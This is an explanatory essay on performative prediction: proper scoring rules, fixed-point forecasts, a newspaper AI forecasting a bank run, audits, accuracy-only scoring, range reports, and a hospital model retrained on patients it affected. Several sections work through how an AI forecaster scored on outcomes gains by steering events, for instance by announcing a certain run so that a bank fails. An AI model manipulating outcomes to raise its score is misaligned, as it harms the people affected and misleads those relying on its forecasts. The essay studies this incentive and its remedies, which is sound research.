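# Performative prediction and AI systems that shape the outcomes they are scored on

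## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A prediction is performative when it changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. It can be self-fulfilling, as when a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip and the platform displays it prominently, making the visitor more likely to watch it. It can also be self-defeating, as when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a side road and so many drivers switch to it that the road fills up. Both examples come from *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of what such effects mean for machine learning.

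The term "performative prediction" comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is a sentence that carries out an act. For example, a person who says "I promise" has thereby made a promise. Social scientists have debated forecasts that change what they predict since the 1920s. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of performative prediction in machine learning to a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues on predictive models whose deployment changes the data they later receive.

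A prediction's effect on the outcome also creates an incentive problem when the forecaster is scored on that outcome. The ordinary case, in which the forecaster cannot influence the event, helps explain what goes wrong when it can.

### Paying for an honest probability

A client who buys a forecast of a 70% chance of rain cannot tell from that one day's weather whether 70% was the right number, or even whether the forecaster believed it. The computer scientist John McCarthy took up this problem in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining a client who pays a weatherman according to the weatherman's stated probabilities and the weather that followed. McCarthy's first task was to find a payment rule that would lead the weatherman to reveal his actual beliefs.

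Such a payment rule is called a scoring rule. The forecaster's expected score is the average of the possible payments, each weighted by the probability the forecaster privately gives it. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the client pays the forecaster an amount equal to the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

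The quadratic rule corrects this with a penalty for confidence. It pays twice the stated probability of what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the stated probability of what happened, so the score is zero for a certainty that came true and minus infinity for an event that the forecaster had ruled out. Both are strictly proper. For a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%, they work out as follows (with natural logarithms):

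| Stated chance of rain | Quadratic score if it rains | Quadratic score if it stays dry | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 | −0.76 |

Honesty wins under both rules. For the quadratic rule a little algebra shows why. Write q for the list of true beliefs and p for the list of stated probabilities. The expected score is then

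S(p, q) = ‖q‖² − ‖p − q‖²,

where ‖q‖² is the sum of the squares of the beliefs and ‖p − q‖² is the squared distance between report and belief. The report appears only in the second term, and the best the forecaster can do is to bring that term to zero by reporting q.

The first term is an honest forecaster's expected score, which depends on how predictable the event is. It is 0.50 for a coin toss and about 0.98 for an event with a 99% chance of happening. A weather forecaster can't change this term, but a forecaster with some influence over the event can raise it by making the outcome more predictable.

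McCarthy (1956) explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote this assumption and point out that most work on scoring rules relies on it. The part about the client matters because people usually buy forecasts to act on them. Their actions don't always affect the event, as when a farmer covers hay before forecast rain, but a government that closes schools because of an epidemic forecast may well change the epidemic.

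### The response function

Dropping the assumption requires describing how the event depends on the forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) does this with a response function, f. If the forecaster announces the probability p, the true probability of the event becomes f(p). The paper assumes that the forecaster knows f and that the principal, the person or institution that asks for the forecast, does not. For any other influence on the event, such as a holiday that might bring out more cars, f averages over what the forecaster considers possible.

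For the weather, f is constant because the chance of rain stays at 70% whatever the forecaster announces. For the side road, f decreases as p rises. Suppose the chance of a jam is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the navigation service announces a 0% chance of a jam, many drivers take the side road and the chance is 80%. If the service then announces 80%, most drivers stay away and the chance drops to 32%. Both forecasts are wrong once drivers respond to them. But if the service announces 50%, the chance of a jam is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5, which is 50%. A forecast with f(p) = p is called a fixed point, and it is still correct after it is announced.

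Whether a higher forecast makes an event more or less likely depends on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid an expected jam are hermits. Depositors who rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do so are trackers, and their response makes the event more likely as the forecast rises.

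### Can a public forecast be correct?

In a thesis published in 1928, Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that would invalidate the forecast. He thought this problem was inherent in predicting the social world, unlike the natural world, and that better statistics would not solve it.

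The sociologist Robert Merton was more interested in false forecasts that come true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is solvent in 1932 until a false rumor of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw so much money that the bank fails. Merton noted that predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. He mentioned the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

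Merton's definition is narrower than the mathematical one because his self-fulfilling prophecy has to start out false and then become true through the behavior it provokes. A fixed point only has to be correct once it is public, so the 50% traffic forecast qualifies even though it never misled anyone. Below, "self-fulfilling forecast" means a fixed point. Merton's version does include a danger that the equation f(p) = p omits, which is that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2009) makes this misunderstanding part of the definition. He requires that at least some of the people involved fail to see that their own belief helped produce the result. He adds that such prophecies are very hard to demonstrate empirically.

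In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to Morgenstern in one paper and Herbert Simon in another. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. Simon studied election polls, which can produce a bandwagon effect, when voters move towards the leading party, or an underdog effect, when they move towards the trailing one. All three reasoned that a forecaster who knows how people will react can take the reaction into account. They concluded that there is always some forecast that stays correct after it is published, provided that people's response varies continuously with the forecast.

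One can check this by plotting the response function f in a square with sides of length one, with the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting true probability on the vertical axis. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the two probabilities are equal. At the left edge, the announced probability is 0 and the true probability cannot be negative, so the line for f starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge, the announced probability is 1 and the true probability cannot exceed 1, so the line ends on or below the diagonal. A line drawn from one edge to the other without lifting the pencil must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and any point where it does is a fixed point.

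Let f(p) be the true probability of an event when the published forecast is p. Then f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If f is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that f(p) = p for some p from 0 to 1. This p is a fixed point, where the forecast matches the true probability. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts over any finite number of outcomes. There is only one fixed point if a change in the forecast always moves the true probability by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. Otherwise there may be several.

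Grunberg and Modigliani concluded only that a correct public forecast is possible wherever a correct private one is, as quoted in Rochberg's *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (1967). They said their argument did not establish whether social scientists can make correct private forecasts. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the fixed point, meaning a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the announcement, and might never learn it.

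Trial and error sometimes finds the fixed point. In the side-road example above, suppose the service always announces the frequency of jams that followed its last announcement. Its predictions go from 80% to 32%, then to about 61%, 44% and 54%, and converge on 50%. If drivers react more strongly, so that f(p) = 1 − p, the fixed point is still 50%, but the predictions alternate between 80% and 20% forever.

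The continuity condition also matters, because without it there may be no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers order social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and do nothing otherwise. Distancing always works, and without it infections always spread. On the square, the line for f runs along the top edge until the forecast reaches 50%, then jumps to the bottom edge without touching the diagonal. Any forecast up to 50% leads to many infections and any higher forecast leads to few, so no forecast is correct. Thresholds like this are common wherever an institution acts on a forecast by rule. In economic theory, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases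 it on a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster can at least partly get around the jump by randomizing. In the Covid example, suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to announce 49% or 51%. A large outbreak always follows the 49% forecast and never follows the 51% forecast. Over many rounds, the average forecast and the frequency of large outbreaks are both 50%, so the forecasts would pass a test too coarse to separate 49% from 51%, even though they would be nearly useless to a health ministry. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves a much more general result, that learning algorithms can efficiently find randomized forecasts that pass a chosen collection of statistical tests, however abruptly the outcomes respond. Perdomo regards this as an answer to Morgenstern's question but also as a reason to doubt that it was the right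 question, since forecasts can pass all such tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

### Three routes of influence

The response function describes the influence a forecast has by being announced. People hear the forecast and change what they do, which changes the event. If the forecaster keeps the forecast secret until the event is over, it has no such influence.

Keeping a forecast secret does not stop the forecaster from acting afterwards to make it come true. Suppose someone working on a project writes down a 90% chance that it will finish late. Under the quadratic rule, they receive 0.98 if the project is late and −0.62 if it is on time, so each percentage point they add to the chance of delay raises their expected payment by 0.016. If they had written 10%, they would have an incentive to finish on time. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a few earlier authors, beginning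 with Shi and others in 2009, had studied this kind of manipulation, in which the forecast itself does not affect the outcome. McCarthy's letter conjectured that when the outcome of a business depends entirely on one contractor, the only way to motivate that contractor fully is to sell them the business. Paying for accurate forecasts is a poor substitute because it rewards the contractor for bringing about whichever outcome they predicted.

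A forecaster can also influence the person who supplies the score. If the weatherman's client decides at the end of the day whether it rained, a weatherman who said 90% can persuade the client to count a little drizzle and score 0.98 without any change in the weather. The same can happen wherever the score comes from somebody's report, such as a customer's rating or a survey answer. Neither secrecy nor a ban on outside action prevents this, because the forecaster only has to affect the person making the report.

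### Rewards that come from outcomes

Developers train large language models to predict text using cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithmic rule with its sign reversed. McCarthy's assumption holds in this use because each training document was finished before the model predicted any of its words.

The assumption fails when the training signal is an outcome-based reward, meaning that it comes from what happened after the system acted. The system can then score well by predicting the outcome accurately or by changing it. Suppose that a visitor would click on a clip with probability 70% in its usual place and 90% at the top of the page, and that the platform moves the clip to the top if its model announces 90%. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score is 0.58 for announcing 70% and 0.82 for announcing 90%. If the clip stayed in its usual place, announcing 90% would score only 0.50, so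 the other 0.32 comes from the change in the visitor's behavior. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first component learning and the second steering. Both announcements are fixed points, meaning that each matches the click probability it leads to, so auditing the model's accuracy would reveal no fault in either.

A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score after accounting for its own effect on the outcome. Such a forecast need not be correct. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that strictly proper scoring rules can fail to deter experts from manipulating the world through their predictions.

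How much training rewards a system for steering outcomes depends on what the training procedure compares. A developer can hold the recorded outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecasts to fit them, then collect new outcomes and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions this leads to fixed points, which are also performatively stable (retraining leaves them unchanged), and that it does not favor those with higher scores. Alternatively, the developer can deploy different versions of a system and keep the one with the best results. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction this way, as a decision process in which deploying a model is the action and its measured performance is the reward. In such a search, a gain of 0.32 from influencing the visitor counts as much as the same gain from understanding the visitor better.

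## A newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run

A newspaper uses an AI to forecast whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Oesterheld and colleagues use this example to study what a proper scoring rule rewards when the forecaster has influence. If the newspaper announces the probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

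f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so those three forecasts are fixed points. Every other forecast is wrong once people have read it. For example, if the newspaper announces 30%, the true chance of a run is about 25%, and if it announces 70%, the true chance is about 72%.

### The forecast with the highest score

Suppose the AI knows f and picks the forecast with the highest expected score under the quadratic rule. For a yes-or-no event, a forecast of p scores 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it doesn't. Announcing 90% makes the chance of a run 90%, so the expected score is 0.9 × 0.98 − 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.82. Announcing 10% also scores 0.82, while announcing 60% scores only 0.52.

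The AI can get a higher expected score from an incorrect forecast than from any of these three correct ones. If it announces that a run is certain, the true probability of a run is f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946. The score is 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. The highest-scoring forecast that keeps depositors calm is about 3%. The true probability is then 0.03 + 1.5 × 0.07 × 0.57 × 0.87, or about 8.2%, and the expected score is about 0.844.

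| Announced chance of a run | True chance of a run | Score for an honest forecast of the true chance | Penalty for error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

So the performatively optimal forecast is that a run is certain, and a run very probably follows. If the newspaper had announced a 10% chance, the forecast would have been correct and the bank would probably have survived.

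The quadratic rule favors neither outcome, as the tie between 10% and 90% shows. The AI forecasts a run because the newspaper can push the chance of one closer to 100% than to zero. No forecast lowers it much below 8.1%, but a forecast of certain disaster raises it to 94.6%. If depositors responded in the mirror-image way, the AI would announce that a run was impossible.

The logarithmic rule leads to a similar forecast, but the AI stays below 100% because the rule gives an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong. The best-scoring forecast is about 97%, which makes the true probability of a run about 94%.

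### Why extreme outcomes pay

The third and fourth columns of the table explain the result. They are the two parts of the expected quadratic score, the reward for predictability and the penalty for error. For two outcomes, with q as the true probability after the announcement, that score is

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

When the AI raises its forecast from 90% to 100%, it gains 0.078 because the event becomes more predictable and loses 0.006 because the forecast becomes less accurate.

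The Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), has the same structure. Boeken and colleagues split its expected value into the variance of the event, q(1 − q), and the squared error, (p − q)².

Other proper rules have this feature too. A 2007 theorem by Gneiting and Raftery implies that under any strictly proper rule, the expected score equals G(q) minus a penalty for error, where G is a strictly convex function. A strictly convex curve bends upwards throughout, like a hanging chain, so its highest point is at one end or both. A designer can't remove the incentive by making G flat, because the rule would then stop penalizing errors.

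If several forecasts are correct, convexity also means that one lying between two others, such as the 60% forecast here, always scores less than at least one of them. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are symmetric, so they give the highest score to the correct forecast furthest from 50%. An asymmetric rule can instead reward making one particular outcome more likely, even if that makes the event harder to predict.

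### A single correct forecast does not solve the problem

The AI's incentive to mislead doesn't depend on there being three correct forecasts to choose from, as there are in the bank example. Suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so that each percentage point added to the forecast adds half a point to the true probability. The only fixed point is 60%, which has an expected score of 0.52.

Here the expected quadratic score for announcing p is 0.4 + 0.2p. This rises with p, so the best report is 100%. The true probability is then 80%, and the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60. Under the logarithmic rule, the best report is about 82%, which makes the true probability about 71%.

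Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule is vulnerable in this way. For any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function whose only fixed point is that probability, but under which some other report scores higher. In these constructions, a change in the forecast always changes the true probability by a smaller amount, so the forecaster's influence diminishes instead of compounding.

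A more general result comes from asking what happens when the forecaster changes a report slightly. For an event with two outcomes, the expected score changes at the rate

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p).

The first term rewards moving the report towards the true probability, while the second rewards moving the true probability towards an extreme with a higher expected score. At a fixed point the first term is zero, but the second usually isn't. At the 90% fixed point in the bank example, f′ is 0.64 and G′ is 1.6 under the quadratic rule, so raising the forecast by one percentage point adds about 0.01 to the expected score.

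The second term is zero at a fixed point only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event, or if G is level there. Under the quadratic rule, G is level only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a smooth response function drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, the probability of such a coincidence is zero, so optimal reports are almost never fixed points.

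The theorem covers only reports that give every outcome a positive probability. If announcing a 100% chance of a run guaranteed one, that announcement would be a fixed point and would also have the best possible quadratic score.

### How wrong the best forecast can be

The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence and on the scoring rule. Let L be the largest amount by which the true probability can move for each unit of change in the forecast. For two outcomes, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive says that a performatively optimal report p satisfies

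|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

The fraction measures the reward for shifting the event relative to the strength of the penalty for error. Under the quadratic rule it equals |p − ½|, so the error is at most L/2. In the linear example L is 0.5, so the error can be at most 25 percentage points, and it is actually 20. Under the logarithmic rule the bound is about 0.22L, or roughly 11 points in that example, and the best report's error is very close to it.

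The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence. If the correct forecast is still 60% but the slope is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the report with the best expected quadratic score is 61.25% and the true probability is about 60.1%, a difference few readers would notice.

But a forecast with a small error can still have a large effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the only correct forecast is 80%, and below that the true probability falls almost one for one with the forecast. If the forecaster announces 0%, the true probability drops to 2.4%. The expected quadratic score is then 0.952, compared with 0.68 for the correct forecast of 80%. The 0% forecast is off by only 2.4 percentage points, but it makes the event almost 78 points less likely than the correct forecast would have.

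When L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best report's distance from it is at most the error bound divided by 1 − L. As L approaches 1, this limit grows until it is uninformative, and provably no scoring rule avoids this. A client therefore can't tell whether a forecast steered the event just by checking that the forecast was nearly right.

### An exponential rule for two outcomes

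Because the error bound depends on G′/G″, a designer can try to make that ratio small everywhere. With the exponential function G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, the ratio is 1/K, so the error is at most L/K. To keep the error within one percentage point in the linear example, the designer sets K to 50. The best report is then 62%, and the true probability is 61%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any known limit on the forecaster's influence, a rule of this kind can make the error as small as the client wishes. They also think such a rule is impractical, because the stakes differ enormously between forecasts. With K at 50, the penalty for a small error is about 4,000 times as large when the event has a two-thirds chance as when it has an even chance. In the bank example, the true probability can move by as much as 1.245 points for each point the forecast moves, so the same accuracy requires a K of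 about 125, which raises the ratio to about a billion.

No human forecaster could expect a client to pay like that. An AI trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well around two-thirds and badly around one-half, since errors around one-half would barely affect its score. Changing the formula won't help much, because every two-outcome rule with the same guarantee provably has stakes that vary exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. This holds even for probabilities between a quarter and three-quarters.

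The exponential rule also gives the forecaster a strong interest in the outcome. It rewards honest forecasts more when the probability is high, so in the bank example the AI would forecast a run at near 90%. If the designer applied the formula to the probability of no run instead, the AI would forecast a run at a little under 10%. That would suit the depositors, but the client would have to decide beforehand which outcome was better and would then be rewarding the AI for bringing it about.

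### Three or more outcomes

Suppose the newspaper also forecasts whether the government will rescue the bank, making three possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in this case no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given L.

Their proof is easiest to follow as geometry. With two outcomes, each forecast is a point on a line, but with three it is a point in a triangle. G is a surface above the triangle, and honest forecasts along any one of its contour lines have the same expected score. Once the forecaster has made a report, the expected score depends only on how far the true probabilities lie from the report in the uphill direction.

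In the paper's example, the response function shifts the true probabilities uphill, toward a higher expected score, when the report moves sideways. The forecaster gains from the uphill shift and loses almost no score from the sideways error. This is impossible with two outcomes, because the possible forecasts lie on a line, which has no sideways direction.

As L gets smaller, the unavoidable error shrinks at most in proportion. However, the proof's construction produces an error of only about 0.013L, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities. So the theorem rules out a perfect repair, but it doesn't show that the best available rule would leave large errors.

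### Simulated forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the quadratic rule to estimate typical errors. For two outcomes, they used straight-line response functions with slopes from 0 to 1. The worst errors reached the theoretical maximum at slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes, these errors fell because the true probability followed the forecast so closely that even an extreme forecast was nearly right.

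They generated 1,000 random response functions with five possible outcomes. For each function, they drew five probability distributions at random, one for each outcome that the forecaster might declare certain. A less confident forecast produced a weighted average of the five. They then calculated the performatively optimal report and compared it with the true probabilities that resulted from it.

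They abandoned 52 runs that took more than 120 seconds, which left 948. The mean error, again measured as a straight-line distance, was 0.100. An error of that size could come from one probability being 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. Half of the runs had errors below 0.076, and a quarter had errors above 0.138.

Errors tended to be larger with more influence, but the correlation was only 0.31. They were somewhat more strongly correlated, at 0.41, with how far the fixed point (the correct forecast) was from giving all five outcomes equal chances.

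These figures come from a toy model with linear response functions, which were sampled by computer and not based on any real audience. A newspaper's readers might respond nonlinearly, ignoring most forecasts but panicking at one that crosses some threshold. The simulations also assumed that the forecaster knew f perfectly and could exploit it perfectly. They show how large the distortion can be under those assumptions, but they did not involve a trained AI.

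### AI forecasters in training

Developers now train language models with proper scoring rules on real events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-32B for its forecasts once the events had resolved, and improved its Brier score by 27%. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents on questions that already have answers, and proves that honest forecasts maximize the reward provided no information about the outcome leaks to the agent. The agent can't change the outcomes during training because they are settled before it makes its forecasts.

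*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live training environment in which a model makes forecasts and is rewarded once the outcomes are known. A forecast could change its own outcome if somebody acted on it in time. But the training method wouldn't necessarily reward the model for influencing the outcome, because it compares several forecasts for the same question and scores them all against the same outcome. If one forecast made the event more predictable, all of them would be scored against that more predictable event, and the comparison would still favor whichever was closest to what happened.

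The bank-run incentive would return if the developer instead deployed several versions of the model and kept the best scorer.

### Auditing the forecaster

A client might also audit forecasters to catch those who exaggerate. Chan gives the example of an investigator who could subpoena the documents of a financial institution that misreports an economic figure. In his model, a forecaster who fails an audit receives a penalty c. The chance of failing grows with the distance between the forecast and the true probability, for instance as the square of that distance.

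Adding such audits to a proper scoring rule reduces exaggeration but does not eliminate it. One of Chan's models covers the linear example above. In that example, the forecaster's best report is 0.6 + 0.05/c, where c is the fine for failing an audit divided by the difference between the best and worst possible scores. If the fine equals that difference, the forecaster announces 65%. If the fine is five times as large, the forecaster still announces 61%. No finite fine brings the report down to 60%, because the gain from a small exaggeration is proportional to its size, while the chance of failing an audit is proportional to the square of its size.

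Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed salary instead of paying for its score. The forecaster still pays the fine after a failed audit. The outcome no longer affects the forecaster's income, and the only way to minimize the expected fine is to report the true probability.

This works in the model because the auditor's chance of catching a misreport depends on the true probability. Chan acknowledges that the model assumes the auditor knows this probability, but an auditor who knew it would have little need for a forecaster. The assumption is more reasonable for a human expert, whose notes and emails may reveal a private estimate that differs from the reported one. For an AI, the auditor would need a way to find out what the system expected, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

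It is also unclear which probability the auditor should use. Chan counts a report as honest if it matches the probability that held before the forecast, but the forecast can change that probability. In one of his own models, a confident election forecast leads the favorite's supporters to stay at home. If the candidate starts with a 90% chance, announcing 90% reduces it to about 64%. A forecast of about 78% would match the chance that results from announcing it, but the forecaster would pay a fine for giving it under Chan's rule.

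An auditor could instead check whether the forecast was correct after publication. But forecasts of 10% and 90% would both pass, so the audit wouldn't prevent the AI from choosing the one that ruins the bank. A fixed salary also gives the forecaster little reason to study the bank carefully, and Chan says scoring rules should reward forecasters for learning as well as deter manipulation.

### Paying only for accuracy

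Boeken and colleagues propose removing the reward for predictability while still using observed outcomes. The client penalizes the forecaster only for the estimated squared error between its forecast and the true probability. One outcome isn't enough for this estimate, because a single bank run can't show whether its probability was 60% or 95%. With two or more outcomes produced by the same forecast, the client can estimate the variance and subtract it.

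For n independent outcomes, let m be the fraction in which the event happened. The charge is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

Suppose one forecast covers two similar banks that each respond as in the linear example. If the AI announces 100%, each bank has an 80% chance of a run. The charge is 1 if neither bank has a run, which happens 4% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The average charge is therefore 0.04, the square of the 20-point error. If the AI announces 60%, the charge is 0.16 when both banks have runs, −0.24 when one does and 0.36 when neither does. These outcomes have probabilities of 36%, 48% and 16%, so the average charge is zero.

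The honest forecast now has the lowest average charge, and the client didn't need to know f. With only two outcomes the charge is noisy, but the noise doesn't change its average, so the incentive stays the same. Comparable outcomes are hard to find. A run at a particular bank may happen only once, and a run at one bank can cause a run at another, which makes the two outcomes dependent.

The method also gives the AI no incentive to choose one correct forecast over another. In the original bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected charge of zero, so the AI would no longer gain by bringing about the most predictable outcome, but it could announce any of the three. Retraining doesn't solve this problem, because the fixed point it reaches may depend on where the model starts.

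### Reporting a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, treats this remaining choice as the main danger. In his example, a founder asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove correct if announced. The AI therefore decides the startup's chance of success when it chooses which number to report. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use that freedom to bring about outcomes it prefers.

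He proposes that the AI report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The set should be the smallest one that remains correct however readers narrow it down. If readers adopt any part of the set as their own estimate and act on it, the resulting true probability must lie in the set, and every value in the set must be one that some such reading would produce.

When the answer has to be a range, this rule often gives one that runs from the probability that would hold if the AI gave no answer to the fixed point that someone would reach from there by repeatedly correcting the forecast. Heitzig proves this for continuous response functions that never decrease, provided the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions to the individual numbers in it.

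Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. Announcing 30% would lower the true chance to about 25%, announcing 25% would lower it further, and the sequence would converge on 10%. The AI would therefore report a range from 10% to 30%. If the chance without a forecast were 70%, the range would be 70% to 90%. The bank's situation before the forecast determines which range the AI reports, so the AI cannot choose between calm and panic.

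This approach makes the forecast less precise, and the condition about readers' reactions may fail. The uncertainty itself might alarm depositors who would stay calm at a forecast of either 10% or 30%. The AI must also estimate how people would respond to forecasts it never makes. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, since only the forecast the newspaper publishes can be tested against events.

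## A hospital risk model retrained on the patients it affected

Unlike the AI in the bank-run example, most predictive models do not choose a forecast based on how people will respond to it. A developer fits a model to past records, an institution uses it, and some months later the developer refits it to newer records. If people acted on the model's predictions in the meantime, the newer records include the effects of those actions.

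Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict the risk of death for patients with a certain disease. Doctors treat patients less aggressively when the predicted risk is high, because they expect treatment to be futile. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the model predicts the same risk, p, for every patient. The death rate then becomes 0.3 + 0.5p, the same response function as in the linear example above.

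The hospital starts with a model that predicts no risk of death. Doctors do everything they can, and 30% of the patients die. The developer refits the model to these records, so it now predicts 30%. Doctors then treat patients a little less intensively, 45% die, and the next refitted model predicts 45%.

| Round | Predicted risk | Resulting death rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 0.300 |
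| 2 | 30% | 45% | 0.270 |
| 3 | 45% | 52.5% | 0.255 |
| 4 | 52.5% | 56.3% | 0.248 |
| Limit | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |

Each retraining halves the gap between the prediction and 60%, so after six retrainings the gap is less than one percentage point. Although nobody chose a prediction for its effect on patients, the death rate climbs towards twice its original level while the model's error falls in every round.

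### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process converges. They describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of records that the hospital would collect after deploying the model with those parameters. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a record z, which contains a patient's features and outcome. The performative risk is the average loss on the records that the model itself brings about:

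PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

"Risk" here means average error and has nothing to do with danger to patients. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model only needs the lowest average loss on the data that its own deployment produced. Retraining searches for such a model by repeating one step:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

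The paper proves that these steps converge to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, is an upper bound on how far the distribution of records can shift per unit change in the parameters. Earth mover's distance measures this shift as the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The curvature, γ, is a lower bound on how sharply the loss bends upwards as the parameters change. The smoothness, β, is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the record or the parameters change.

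The proof compares two models whose parameters are a distance d apart. Deploying them produces records that differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. Each loss curve bends by at least γ, so the lowest points of the two curves are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining brings the two models closer together, and both converge to the same stable point.

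In the hospital example, raising the prediction by one percentage point causes another 0.5% of patients to die, so ε is 0.5. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so εβ/γ is also 0.5. This is why each round of retraining halved the distance to 60%.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Strong influence can cause this, and so can an abrupt response like the one in the Covid example, where no stable forecast exists. A loss with no curvature can also cause it. If the loss is a straight line in θ, its lowest point is always at one end of the permitted range, so a tiny shift in the records can flip the model from one extreme to the other, and the next retraining flips it back. In ordinary machine learning, curvature mainly makes training faster, but Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that when a model influences its own data, retraining can fail without curvature, however weak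 that influence is.

A real hospital also sees a limited number of patients between retrainings. The paper extends the theorem to this case under a stricter condition, ε < γ/(2β), and shows that the model then very probably ends up near the stable point. But the number of new records the theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of variables in each record.

### Stable models and optimal models

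The paper proves that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the record. In the hospital example L is 1, so the limit is 50 percentage points. The actual distance is 40 points, because the performatively optimal prediction is 100%, the best-scoring report found earlier for this response function.

At that prediction, 80% of the patients die. The model that predicts no risk produces the lowest death rate, 30%, but also the largest error in the table. Neither stability nor optimality measures how the patients fare unless the loss includes it.

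When a model distinguishes between patients, retraining can also widen the differences it finds. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example with two groups, which they present as a biased coin. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of the other would have a bad outcome if the model predicted 50% for both, and that each point by which a prediction departs from 50% moves the true rate 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 62.5% and 37.5%, and both predictions are correct. The optimal model predicts about 67% and 33%, but the resulting true rates are about 63% and 37%. It exaggerates the difference for the same reason as the AI in the bank-run example.

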